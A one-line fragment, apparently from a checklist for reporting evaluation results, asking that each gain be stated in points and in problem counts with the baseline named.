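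- Each gain in points and in number of problems, with the name of the baseline, because a percentage alone can describe six problems or sixty.
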